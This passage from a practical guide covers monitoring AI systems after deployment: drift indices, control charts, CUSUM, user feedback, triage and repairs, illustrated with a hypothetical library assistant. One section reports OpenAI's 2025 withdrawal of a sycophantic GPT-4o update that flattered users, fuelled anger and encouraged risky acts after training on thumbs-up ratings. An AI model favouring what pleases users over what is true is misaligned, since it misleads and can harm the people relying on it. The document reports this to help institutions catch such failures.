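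The usual limits are the same regardless of the number of cases. With 50 questions in the three groups, chance would push the PSI above 0.1 about 8% of the time, but with 4,000, anything above 0.0015 would be unusual. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) provides a standard error for the index, which an institution can use to test whether a shift is larger than chance would explain.

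That solves one problem, but in large samples even trivial shifts are statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change. The index also becomes infinite if a group was empty at the baseline, as a group for questions about a new service would be.

Another proposed measure, the overlap, is easier to explain to a library committee. It is the sum of the smaller of each group's two shares, here 40% + 30% + 20% = 90%. For deciding what to do, though, it's most useful to multiply each group's new share by its known error rate, as in the calculation of 9.5%.

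### Late, missing and contaminated labels

Measuring error directly requires labels, which often come late. A bank that predicts whether a customer will default within a year has to wait a year to find out. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. The outcome was typically known after one to three days for a system that predicted transfers to intensive care, but only after two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis. Most of the example library's answers never get a label, because nobody reads them except the person who asked.

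Labels can also disappear when people stop doing the work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that if radiologists no longer read the X-rays an AI system classifies as normal, hospitals can't run their usual audits of discrepancies. It suggests having radiologists read a random selection. The German National Library can partly make up for missing labels by using printed editions that librarians have categorised. However, Poley and colleagues mention that the library also categorises selected print publications automatically, so the supply of independent labels could shrink.

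Even when labels exist, the system may have influenced them. Take the invented case from the last section, in which 100 of 1,000 suggested headings are wrong and reviewers catch 70. If the library later compares the suggestions with its finished catalogue, the 30 errors that reviewers accepted count as correct, and the system appears to be wrong 7% of the time instead of 10%. If reviewers become careless and catch only 40, the apparent error rate drops to 4%. The catalogue is getting worse while the measurement improves. (This leaves aside correct headings that reviewers rejected.)

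In hospitals, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. If a system warns that a patient is deteriorating and staff intervene in time, the records may show a warning followed by no deterioration.

The best protection is to have librarians index a small random sample of publications, perhaps 50 a month, unaided, as the last section suggested. This takes longer than checking suggestions, but it's the only part of the record that the system can't have influenced directly.

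### Estimating accuracy without labels

The 9.5% figure for the example library is an estimate made without new labels. It combines old error rates with the new mix of questions, so it is right as long as the error rate for each type of question stays the same. If the new questions about forms are harder than the old ones, the estimate is too low. It would also miss the change in Sunday hours.

Another approach estimates the error rate from the model's confidence. If a model gives each answer a probability of being correct, and the average is 0.92, the estimated error rate is 8%. This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the answers it rates at 0.9 are correct. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration often deteriorated before other measures did, so a confidence-based estimate may fail just when an institution needs it. An assistant that relies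 on an outdated page will also give the same confidence ratings as it did when the page was current.

Dolin and colleagues discuss replacing the real label with a substitute that arrives sooner, such as readmission to hospital within 30 days instead of an outcome at 90 days. They warn that such substitutes add noise and can themselves become less reliable. They also mention black box shift estimation, which uses a model's predictions on unlabelled cases to estimate how much the mix of outcomes has changed. It assumes that cases with a given outcome look the same as before.

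Each of these methods depends on an assumption that only labels can confirm. A library can still use them, as it might use an AI judge, to decide what reviewers should look at first, as long as reviewers also continue to check the random sample.

### Control charts

Factories have long had the same problem of telling a real decline from an unlucky sample. A *control chart* plots each measurement against a limit that chance would rarely exceed, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) from the baseline. With a baseline error rate of p and n answers checked each time, the upper limit is:

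np + 3 × √(np(1 − p))

For a weekly sample of 200 answers and a baseline error rate of 8%, the chart's upper limit is the expected number of errors plus three standard deviations, or 16 + 3 × 3.84 = 27.5, so the chart raises an alarm at 28 errors. If the error rate doesn't change, a false alarm occurs about once in 360 weeks.

The chart catches sudden failures well but small declines poorly. If the true error rate rises to 10%, the assistant gives 80 more wrong answers a week, yet a weekly sample of 200 contains the 28 or more errors needed to trigger an alarm only about 4% of the time. The average wait for an alarm is 23 weeks, with a 1 in 20 chance of waiting more than 67.

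Lowering the limit reveals a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The example library's committee earlier chose 24 errors as the point at which the system owner must investigate. If the library applies this rule every week, it will notice a rise to 10% after about five weeks on average, but it will also investigate a false alarm about once every 33 weeks.

### The cumulative sum method

This kind of control chart uses only the current week's result. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) method keeps a running total, so several slightly bad weeks add up. Bourazas (2026) describes the method in *Statistical Process Control*. Applying it here takes four steps.

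1. Choose the decline worth detecting, such as a rise from p₀ = 8% to p₁ = 10%.
2. Calculate the reference value k, the number of errors to subtract each week:

   k = −n × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁)))

For 200 answers this is 17.9, which the library rounds to 18, about halfway between the 16 errors expected at 8% and the 20 expected at 10%. Each week, the library adds the number of errors to the running total and subtracts 18. If the result is negative, the library sets it to zero, so that a run of good weeks can't hide a later decline. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit, here 17.

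| Week | Errors in 200 answers | Errors minus 18 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | +2 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 | −1 | 4 |
| 7 | 23 | +5 | 9 |
| 8 | 22 | +4 | 13 |
| 9 | 19 | +1 | 14 |
| 10 | 22 | +4 | 18 (alarm) |

No single week reached 24 errors, let alone 28. The total also gives a rough date for the change, the week after it was last at zero, so the owner should ask what happened around week 4.

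With these settings, CUSUM detects a rise to 10% after about nine weeks on average, 14 weeks sooner than the three-sigma chart. At 80 extra wrong answers a week, about 1,100 extra wrong answers would accumulate in those 14 weeks. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms.

| Weekly rule | Average wait after a rise to 10% | Average wait after a rise to 12% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
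| 24 errors or more | 5 weeks | 2 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 28 errors or more (three sigma) | 23 weeks | 5 weeks | 360 weeks |
| CUSUM total of 17 or more | 9 weeks | 3 weeks | 410 weeks |

CUSUM loses its advantage when a change is large. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of measurements needed to detect a shift, using single measurements that follow a normal distribution. For a shift of one standard deviation, a three-sigma chart needs 43.9 measurements and CUSUM needs 10.4. For a shift of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart needs 2.0 and CUSUM needs 2.6. Many users therefore run both, which is easy because both methods use the same weekly count.

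The calculation depends heavily on the baseline. If the example library's true error rate at adoption was 9%, but the first sample happened to show 8%, CUSUM would raise an alarm about every 28 weeks even though nothing had changed. The library should set its baseline from more than one sample. Eight weeks of checking gives 1,600 answers and a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

Consecutive weeks may also resemble each other, for instance during school holidays, which makes false alarms more common. In one of Bourazas's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between successive measurements cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 measurements to 38.

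After staff correct a fault or install a new model, they can start the total at half the limit instead of zero. This "headstart" is useful because nobody yet knows whether the repair has worked. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that it shortened the wait for an alarm from 10.4 measurements to 6.35 after a shift of one standard deviation, and made false alarms only slightly more frequent.

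A library that can check only a few answers a day could update the total after every answer. *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) applies this version to electronic parts that rarely fail. In a simulated example with a normal failure rate of 1%, each failure adds 0.96 to the total, each sound part subtracts 0.04, and an alarm goes off when the total reaches 1, so two failures within about 25 parts are enough to trigger it. When the failure rate rises to 6%, half of all alarms come within about 30 parts. If the rate stays at 1%, there is an even chance of a false alarm within about 410 parts.

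### Testing against a tolerated decline

An alarm on a control chart means that the error rate has probably risen above the baseline, but not necessarily by more than the institution can tolerate. Dolin and colleagues propose a separate test for that. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with "statistically valid" monitoring, meaning methods with known rates of false alarms and missed problems. They first test whether the data have changed. If so, they test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that the institution set in advance.

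The example library's committee tolerates an error rate of up to 12%. Reviewers would have to find at least 33 errors in 200 answers to conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that the true rate was higher than that. The chart's 28 errors are good evidence that the rate has risen from 8%, but if the true rate were exactly 12%, about 22% of samples would contain at least that many errors by chance.

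This test assumes that the system is acceptable until the data show otherwise. Dolin and colleagues describe it as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but it can't do that with small samples. If the assistant's true error rate were 14%, a sample of 200 would reach 33 errors only about 18% of the time, so failing to find a decline in 200 answers isn't evidence that there was none. An institution that wants to show that its system is still good enough should reverse the burden of proof by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below its limit, which takes larger samples.

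Testing for changed data first could also lead people to skip necessary work. The first stage of Dolin and colleagues' framework includes a test for concept drift, which needs labels. A library that skipped this test and monitored only the inputs would not go on to discover the outdated Sunday hours.

The paper also warns about running many tests at once. A library that monitored 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would get at least one false alarm in 64% of rounds. The library should either correct for this or choose in advance two or three measures that can trigger action. This is a position paper about predictive models in medicine, and it explicitly excludes language models. It reports no experiment showing that hospitals using these tests catch more problems.

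### Repeated tests of language models

A language model's answers can vary between runs, so an adopter that runs its reference set once in March and once in June could see a change that is only noise.

Suppose the example library's assistant always gets 240 of the 300 reference questions right, always gets 12 wrong, and gets each of the other 48 right three times out of four. Its average score is 276, or 92%. A single run will usually score between 270 and 282, and two single runs can differ by eight questions even when nothing has changed. If the library runs the full set five times whenever it tests the assistant and compares the averages, a difference of more than about four questions is unlikely to be chance.

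Comparing results question by question also helps. An unstable question of this kind would fail all five runs only about once in 1,000 tries, so if the assistant used to answer a question correctly every time and now gets it wrong every time, something has probably changed, even if the overall score hasn't. The library should keep the settings and instructions the same and record the model version, or it won't know what changed.

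The answers in the reference set can go out of date, however often the library repeats the test. If the Sunday hours change and nobody updates either the source page or the reference set, the assistant will give the old hours and still get full marks. Whoever changes a service should therefore tell the staff who maintain the reference set.

### What has happened to systems in use

Kopanitsa's study provides some of the most detailed evidence of decline so far. It followed four hospital systems for 18 to 24 months and left the models, their inputs and their alert thresholds unchanged. It measured the AUC, which shows how well a system ranks patients by risk, and the calibration slope. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme.

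| System | AUC before use | First 6 months | Later | Slope before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the ward and sepsis systems still ranked patients almost as well as before use, but their risk estimates were already less reliable. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed the decline late. The scan-assessment system fits this pattern less well because its AUC fell early and by more than that of the other systems. The diagnostic system ranked patients nearly as well at the end as before use, and its small drop in AUC is within the margin of error.

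In all four systems, calibration was worse when inputs were missing, but it had little connection with changes in the patients' age, sex and similar characteristics. In the ward and sepsis systems, the missing items were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. This suggests checking whether inputs arrive complete and on time, as well as whether their mix has changed. A library, for example, could count publications without a readable table of contents, or source pages that fail to load.

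The study is limited to four systems from one organisation, and the link it found with missing data is a correlation. Part of the drop between validation and the first six months may reflect easier validation data rather than a change over time. The further decline after six months is harder to explain that way.

Other evidence is more mixed. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found some degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this isn't the share of tools that will degrade in use. It calls decline a risk that is neither universal nor inevitable. The US Veterans Health Administration's risk algorithm, described earlier, showed relatively minor drift over three years. A system can evidently stay stable for years or lose calibration within months, and nobody can tell in advance which.

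### How often to check

The right interval is still an open question. According to Rao and colleagues, participants in the NIST workshops asked whether the calendar or particular events should determine it, and one wondered, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The cost of waiting is easier to work out:

extra wrong outputs = extra errors per week × weeks until somebody notices

Suppose the example library can check 800 answers every four weeks, either 200 a week or all 800 at once, using a three-sigma limit either way. If the error rate rises to 10%, the average delay before detection is similar, at about 22 weeks with weekly checks and 19 with four-weekly checks. If a fault suddenly pushes the error rate to 20%, the assistant gives 480 extra wrong answers a week. Weekly checks would detect this after half a week on average, when about 250 extra wrong answers had gone out. Four-weekly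 checks would take two weeks on average, when about 960 had gone out. Weekly samples also allow the library to use CUSUM, which reduces the delay for the smaller rise to about eight weeks. For the same amount of work, small frequent samples are therefore usually better than large rare ones.

Measuring accuracy more often than labels arrive is of little use. Labels for the hospital system that predicts outcomes after a scan take 7 to 30 days to arrive, so a daily accuracy figure would mostly describe predictions made weeks earlier. Daily counts of missing inputs would be more useful while waiting for the labels.

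Some changes call for a check whenever they happen, including a new model, a revised vocabulary, different opening hours or a new group of users. The German National Library replaces its models several times a year, so an annual evaluation would miss some of them.

A sensible plan for the example library would be to count inputs and outputs automatically every day, have reviewers judge 200 random answers every week, and run the reference set monthly and after every known change. In Kopanitsa's study, calibration was already worse in the first three months of use, which is a reason not to begin with quarterly or yearly checks. If a year passes without a real decline, the library could reduce the weekly sample to 100. The three-sigma limit would then be 17 errors, and a sudden rise in the error rate to 20% would still trigger an alarm in about four weeks out of five.

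## Collecting and using feedback from users and staff

The example library's reviewers judge 200 answers a week, but users see all 4,000. Users also learn things that reviewers can't check from a desk, such as whether the branch was open when they got there. Their feedback helps staff find faults, but it is a poor measure of how common those faults are because most people who get a wrong answer don't report it.

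### Six channels

| Channel | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Which answers people disliked | The reason, and errors that people didn't notice |
| Free-text reports | What went wrong and what happened next | People who have no time to write or find it hard |
| Complaints and appeals | Harm that somebody thought worth pursuing | Small errors, and people who don't know they can complain |
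| Staff corrections | What experts change in their ordinary work | Errors that staff overlook |
| Reference-desk observations | Users who turn up with a wrong answer | People who never come to the desk |
| Interviews with people who stopped using the system | Why they gave up | People who never tried it |

An appeal, unlike a complaint, asks the institution to change a decision. The example library's assistant only answers questions, so it will rarely lead to an appeal. It is hard to appeal a decision without knowing the reason for it, and the ALA holds that when AI has helped make a decision about a library user, that person has a right to know why.

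Collecting staff corrections takes no extra effort if the software saves them. Staff can also read users' questions. After the University of Calgary library's chatbot went live, the library's team reviewed the questions and wrote custom answers where the standard ones weren't good enough, according to Hanging Together's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library*. The team also rated answers out of five. A failure to answer could still earn two points if the library's website had nothing on the topic. That distinction is useful because different people need to fix missing pages and badly worded answers.

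People who stop using a system also stop rating it, so its ratings can rise because the unhappiest users have left. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google and found that developers who didn't come back had written more negative messages in the weeks before. The correlation was weak (0.15), and people give up tools for many reasons, so it's worth asking them why. Desk staff could do this in passing, with a question like "Did you try the assistant first?"

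The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, combined several of these methods in a web pilot. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) lists 99 remote usability tests, week-long diaries from 15 people and 576 surveys. The team also scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, so it didn't have to rely on users to notice errors.

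### What a report should record

A useful report records the input, the output, the system version, the time, and any harm that followed. A complaint such as "the chatbot is useless" gives staff too little information to fix the problem. With the input and version, the systems librarian can try to reproduce the fault. The output shows whether the assistant was wrong or the user misread it. The time matters because an answer about Sunday hours may have been right in March and wrong in April, and the harm determines how urgent the report is.

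The software can fill in everything except the harm, so the form needs to ask only what was wrong and whether anything happened because of it. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, list other possible questions, such as how serious the problem seems or what the system should have done instead. They also warn that people won't report if it is too much trouble, so each extra question risks losing reports. Some problems develop over weeks of use, and a form that accepts only one exchange would miss them.

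A report contains the user's question, so it raises the same privacy problems as the log. The example library can limit them in several ways:

- The form shows users exactly what they are about to send and lets them delete personal details.
- It attaches only the exchange in question, and earlier parts of the conversation only if the user agrees.
- It doesn't ask for a name or card number. Anyone who wants a reply can leave an email address, which the library stores separately under a report number and deletes once the case is closed.
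- Desk staff write down the question and the wrong answer, but not who asked.

The report needs to include a copy of the exchange, because a reference to the library's full log will be useless if the library deletes that log after 30 days.

### Who responds and who doesn't

Explicit feedback is rare even among people who use a system for their work. In the study by Nam and colleagues, 372 Google developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%). *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that writes AI reviews of research papers voted on 2.5% of the comments.

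A few people can also supply most of the feedback. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined feedback on software that drafts doctors' notes from recorded appointments at a large US hospital system. Doctors commented on 467 of 50,123 appointments (0.93%). All the comments came from 55 of the 470 doctors, and one doctor wrote 151 of them. Problems with sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so often, so the software may be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. The other 415 doctors may have seen just as many errors and corrected them without telling anyone.

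Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops warned that users are likely to ignore pop-up surveys, or that only "people who are unhappy" will answer. The bias isn't always negative, however. Users of the paper-reviewing tool voted up 1.5% of comments and voted down 1.0%. An institution therefore can't assume that its ratings are too negative and adjust them upwards.

Different groups may also report errors at different rates. In the earlier example of questions in several languages, the assistant gave 180 wrong answers a week in the city's main language and 140 in the others. Suppose people who write in the main language flag 8% of their wrong answers and people who write in other languages flag 1%. The library would get about 14 valid flags a week for answers in the main language and one or two for the rest. Staff would conclude that nearly all the errors affected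 people writing in the main language, when 44% affected people writing in other languages.

Reading the messages people already send is one way to hear from more of them. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a rating. The model's label matched the researchers' own in 75% of the cases they checked. But a user may be annoyed even when the answer was right, or satisfied because they believed a plausible error. A library would also need the same privacy approval to analyse its users' moods as for any other use of the log.

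### Why flags can't measure the error rate

Suppose the example library's users flag 5% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, perhaps because they dislike the library's rules. In a normal week, 320 of the 4,000 answers are wrong.

| | Answers | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 320 | 5% | 16 |
| Right | 3,680 | 1% | 37 |
| Total | 4,000 | 1.3% | 53 |

The error rate is 8%, which differs from both the flag rate (1.3%) and the share of flags that turn out to be justified (16 of 53, or 30%).

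The flag rate is also a poor guide to changes in quality. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the number of weekly flags would rise only from 53 to about 66. That number will usually vary between about 39 and 67 by chance alone, so the library could easily miss a doubling. But if the library made the button easier to see and everyone flagged 50% more answers, it would get 79 flags a week with no change in quality.

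In principle, the library could work backwards from the flags:

error rate = (flag rate − b) / (a − b)

Here a is the share of wrong answers that users flag, and b is the share of right ones. The figures above give an error rate of (0.0132 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 8%. But if the library wrongly believed that b was 0.5%, it would calculate an error rate of 18%, and if it believed that b was 1.2%, it would get 3%. To find a and b, reviewers would have to judge a random sample and see which answers users had flagged. A sample of 200 contains about 16 wrong answers, of which users would typically have flagged one or none, far too few to estimate a. The same sample also gives the error rate directly.

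More elaborate corrections have the same problem. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested one on a public collection of chatbot answers, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality and simulated users who were more likely to respond when dissatisfied. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. The paper's method groups interactions by topic and weights each topic by its real share of use. It came within 4 to 13 points of the true quality, but only when given rough prior information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without it, similar models were off by 22 to 33 points. Even the best of these results is no more precise than a random sample of 200 answers, which has a margin of error of about 4 points and doesn't depend on assumptions about who responds.

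### Finding errors nobody thought to look for

Feedback makes faults much easier to find. The example library's reviewers can find 16 wrong answers by reading 53 flagged answers, compared with about 200 random ones.

The larger benefit is that users notice kinds of error that nobody has listed. Suppose the assistant directs wheelchair users to a branch entrance whose lift is out of order. A reviewer who compares the answer with the library's website will mark it correct. Someone who has travelled to the branch will know it is wrong, and is probably more likely than average to complain. This benefit depends on people complaining. If four answers a week have this fault and users flag only 5% of them, the library will wait about five weeks on average for the first report.

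*Ask Indiana Feedback Analysis*, which covers comments on the state of Indiana's AI assistant from June 2024 to May 2026, describes several problems that testing only the answers could miss. Some people couldn't see the reply because the page didn't open far enough, speech input failed, and information about seasonal events was out of date. Others wanted the old search box back. The share of negative comments from the public was higher in the later months, but that doesn't show that the assistant had got worse, because more of the early feedback came from internal testers and from officials evaluating it for other states, who were generally impressed.

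An AI judge may not be able to replace user feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without user feedback. The answers revised with feedback resolved more of the problems, but the AI judge tended to prefer the others.

A library can also ask people to look for faults. In *user-led auditing*, ordinary users test a system deliberately and compare what they find. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a tool for auditing image generators, and notes that users often discover harmful biases that experts miss. Users of the tool explore and inspect images, reflect on them, report problems, and discuss and verify one another's reports. In a field study of several weeks, users found subtle failures, and the professionals who received the reports considered them specific enough to act on. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*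 (2026), which recounts that study, also notes that no fixed group can cover everything people might type into a generative system, and that inventing harmful test cases burdens those who do it.

The example library could invite a dozen regular users, including teenagers and people who speak other languages at home, to spend an afternoon trying to get the assistant to make mistakes. The library could add each new kind of error to the reference set, but it couldn't use the session to estimate how often the assistant makes errors in normal use, because the participants would be looking for failures.

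### From single reports to patterns

Dai, Raji and colleagues argue that reports are most useful when somebody analyses them together. In their proposal, people report individual experiences with a particular system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. They contrast two US systems outside AI. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, but as far as the researchers know, the bureau's collection of complaints hasn't led to wider enforcement. The government's vaccine reporting system looks for side effects that occur unusually often. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

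This is a position paper, and its authors knew of no public reporting system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A library can run a simple version by having someone sort the reports each month by topic, branch and language, and compare them with the number of questions in each group. Ten reports about benefit forms suggest a more widespread problem if people asked 50 questions about the forms than if they asked 3,200. Six reports of a wrong renewal date from the same branch suggest a bad source page, while a single report looks like an isolated error.

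### When ratings become the target

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the new version was *sycophantic*, favouring responses that would please users even when those responses were bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

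OpenAI's use of feedback was part of the cause. During training, a set of "reward signals" scores the model's responses, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

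The tests before launch didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

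User feedback also helped expose the problem. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe people posting examples online of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging users to stop taking their medication. So many people shared similar examples that the pattern was hard to miss. They point out that this depended on luck, since the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. A duller fault that affects only a few people won't spread this way.

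A library could make the same mistake on a small scale. If staff keep rewording the assistant's instructions to get more thumbs-up, the assistant may end up telling borrowers that their fines will probably be cancelled. Reviewers can use ratings to decide where to look, but they should judge for themselves which answer is better. OpenAI now says that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even if the user trial looks good, which gives experts' concerns more weight than before.

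### Sorting reports and replying

Reports need *triage*, a quick first sorting by urgency. No accepted standard exists, so the levels and deadlines below are illustrative. The example library follows five steps.

1. The enquiry desk reads every report on the day it arrives. If it involves somebody's personal data, the desk passes it straight to the IT security team and the data protection officer.
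2. A reviewer checks whether the answer was wrong. For a possible severe error, this happens at once.
3. The reviewer assigns a level according to the harm the answer could do, however politely or angrily the person wrote.
4. The reviewer searches earlier reports and the log for similar cases, then passes the report to the system owner, who arranges the repair.
5. The desk replies to the person and records the outcome.

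| Level | Example | Owner decides what to do | Reply to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | The assistant says the library has cancelled a fine when it hasn't | Same day, including whether to pause | By the end of the next working day |
| Repeated | Third report this month of wrong Sunday hours | Within 3 working days | Within 3 working days |
| Ordinary | One wrong shelf number | Within 10 working days | Within 5 working days |
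| No error | A correct but unwelcome answer about a fee | At the monthly review, if many people misread it | Within 5 working days |

An error can be rated severe on the basis of a single report. The number of reports matters only for lesser errors, where repetition suggests a common cause. Deadlines run from the day the report arrives, so a slow first reading doesn't extend them.

The library should reply to a report without waiting for the fault to be fixed. Someone who wrongly believes they no longer owe a fine needs the right answer immediately, while correcting the source page may take a week. The reply should also say whether the assistant was wrong and what the library will do about it. People who hear nothing may not bother to report the next error. For those who left no address, the library can list corrected faults on the assistant's page, much as Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest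 that administrators announce the problems they have found and the changes they have made.

Recording the outcomes of feedback shows what it is useful for. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Hyperscribe, another system that drafts medical notes, sorted 107 pieces of feedback over three months. They tagged investigations with outcomes such as "improvement made", "customization request" and "customer education". One doctor reported that the system had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The team traced the error to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and switched to better speech recognition, and such reports then fell sharply.

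Over the three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share that was positive rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, take this as a sign that the repairs worked. They may be right, but as with any count of feedback, the trend could also appear if doctors had given up complaining. In the team's controlled tests, the median score stayed at 83% to 84% through three rounds of changes to instructions and design, and rose to about 95% only with newer language models. Those tests might not capture every fault that doctors had reported, but they are a reason to measure whether a repair worked rather than wait to see if complaints stop.

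### Annif's public reports

The Annif team handles much of its feedback publicly. Its code is on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing software, where anyone can read bug reports, discussions about them and proposed changes to the code, called "pull requests". Annif also has a public forum, Annif-users. One of Schumann and Mergel's interviewees said the team tries "to keep everything public".

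A library that runs into a problem can therefore check whether another has already reported it, add its own example and see whether anyone is working on it. Some users also supply fixes. ZBW, the German economics library, has contributed both code and algorithms, a substantial help to a core team of three, and one interviewee called it probably the team's most important partner.

Many other partners don't have the programming skills to take part in this way. The team also keeps in touch with them, because their accounts of how they use Annif reveal strengths and weaknesses that a bug report wouldn't. A cataloguer who keeps seeing an odd heading may never think of opening a GitHub account. Institutions such as ZBW and the German National Library also train their own models, so a bad heading may come from local training data rather than Annif's code, and only that institution can correct the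 data.

Public reporting suits Annif partly because the documents it indexes are mostly public. The example library couldn't publish its users' questions, but it could publish a short description of each fault, without the exchange that revealed it, so that other libraries with the same assistant could check whether theirs makes the same mistake.

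## Correcting faults, updating and withdrawing a system

A complaint or an alarm shows only that something may be wrong. The institution then has to confirm the fault, keep it from harming anyone else, repair it, and deal with the wrong outputs that people have already received.

Suppose six weeks after the example library launched its assistant, a user tells the enquiry desk that they missed the deadline for a housing benefit because the assistant gave them last year's date. Reviewers had known since the launch that the assistant got 20% of questions about benefit forms wrong, compared with 5% of other questions, but they had assumed the benefit questions were just harder. The library responds in eight steps.

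1. Confirm the fault. The systems librarian asks the assistant about the deadline several times and compares the answers with this year's form.
2. Limit the harm. The system owner has the assistant send all questions about forms to the enquiry desk. It goes on answering the other 80%.
3. Find the cause. Most of the wrong answers draw on last year's guide to the forms, which is still among the assistant's source documents.
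4. Choose a repair. Here, removing the old guide is enough.
5. Test the repair. The systems librarian runs the reference set and 40 new questions about forms.
6. Release it. The assistant answers questions about forms again, and reviewers check extra ones for two weeks.
7. Correct past outputs. The library tries to reach people who received wrong answers.
8. Record what happened. The owner notes the cause, the dates and why nobody noticed sooner, and adds questions about deadlines to the reference set.

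The library limits the harm before it knows the cause, because the assistant gives about 23 wrong answers a day about forms and finding the cause could take a week. Confirming a fault can also take more attempts than people expect. If the assistant gives the old date only one time in five, five attempts will all give the correct date about a third of the time.

To narrow down the cause, the systems librarian can paste the correct page into the question. If the assistant then answers correctly, the fault probably lies in the source documents or in how the software searches them. If the answer is still wrong, the fault is more likely in the model or its instructions. Before changing anything, staff should save the current settings and documents, or they may never be able to reproduce the fault. They should also stop the automatic deletion of the relevant logs, if the data protection officer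 agrees.

The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises health services to adapt their existing incident reporting so that it covers all AI-related incidents, clinical or technical. A library that already records accidents and complaints could likewise add a category for AI faults.

### Choosing a repair

The times in the table are rough estimates for a system that the institution controls.

| Repair | Speed | Cost | Main risk |
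|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the source documents | Hours | Low | Another document still contains the old information |
| Change the instructions | Hours to days | Low, plus a full test | Answers to unrelated questions change too |
| Change a threshold | Hours to days | Low, plus a full test | Fewer errors of one kind, more of another |
| Recalibrate | Days to weeks | Moderate, since it needs recent cases with known outcomes | The model still ranks cases as badly as before |
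| Retrain | Weeks to months | High | New errors anywhere, especially if the training data contain mistakes |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Low if staff kept everything | Old faults come back |

Editing a source document is usually the safest repair because its effects are the easiest to predict. Instructions, by contrast, affect every answer. If the library told its assistant always to state a form's deadline, the assistant might invent deadlines for forms that have none.

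A threshold is the minimum confidence a system needs before it makes a suggestion. EMa's thresholds are in a central configuration file that staff can edit easily. In the test described earlier, Poley and colleagues allowed each publication up to seven descriptors with a confidence of at least 0.04. Raising a threshold removes wrong headings but also some correct ones. Suppose a collection should have 1,000 headings. At a low threshold the system suggests 1,350, of which 612 are correct. At a higher one it suggests 700, of which 450 are correct. The change removes 488 wrong headings and loses 162 correct ones, yet F1 barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.53, so the library has to decide whether wrong headings or missing ones matter more.

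Recalibration suits systems that give probabilities. It keeps the model and adjusts the probabilities to fit recent outcomes. A common method works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

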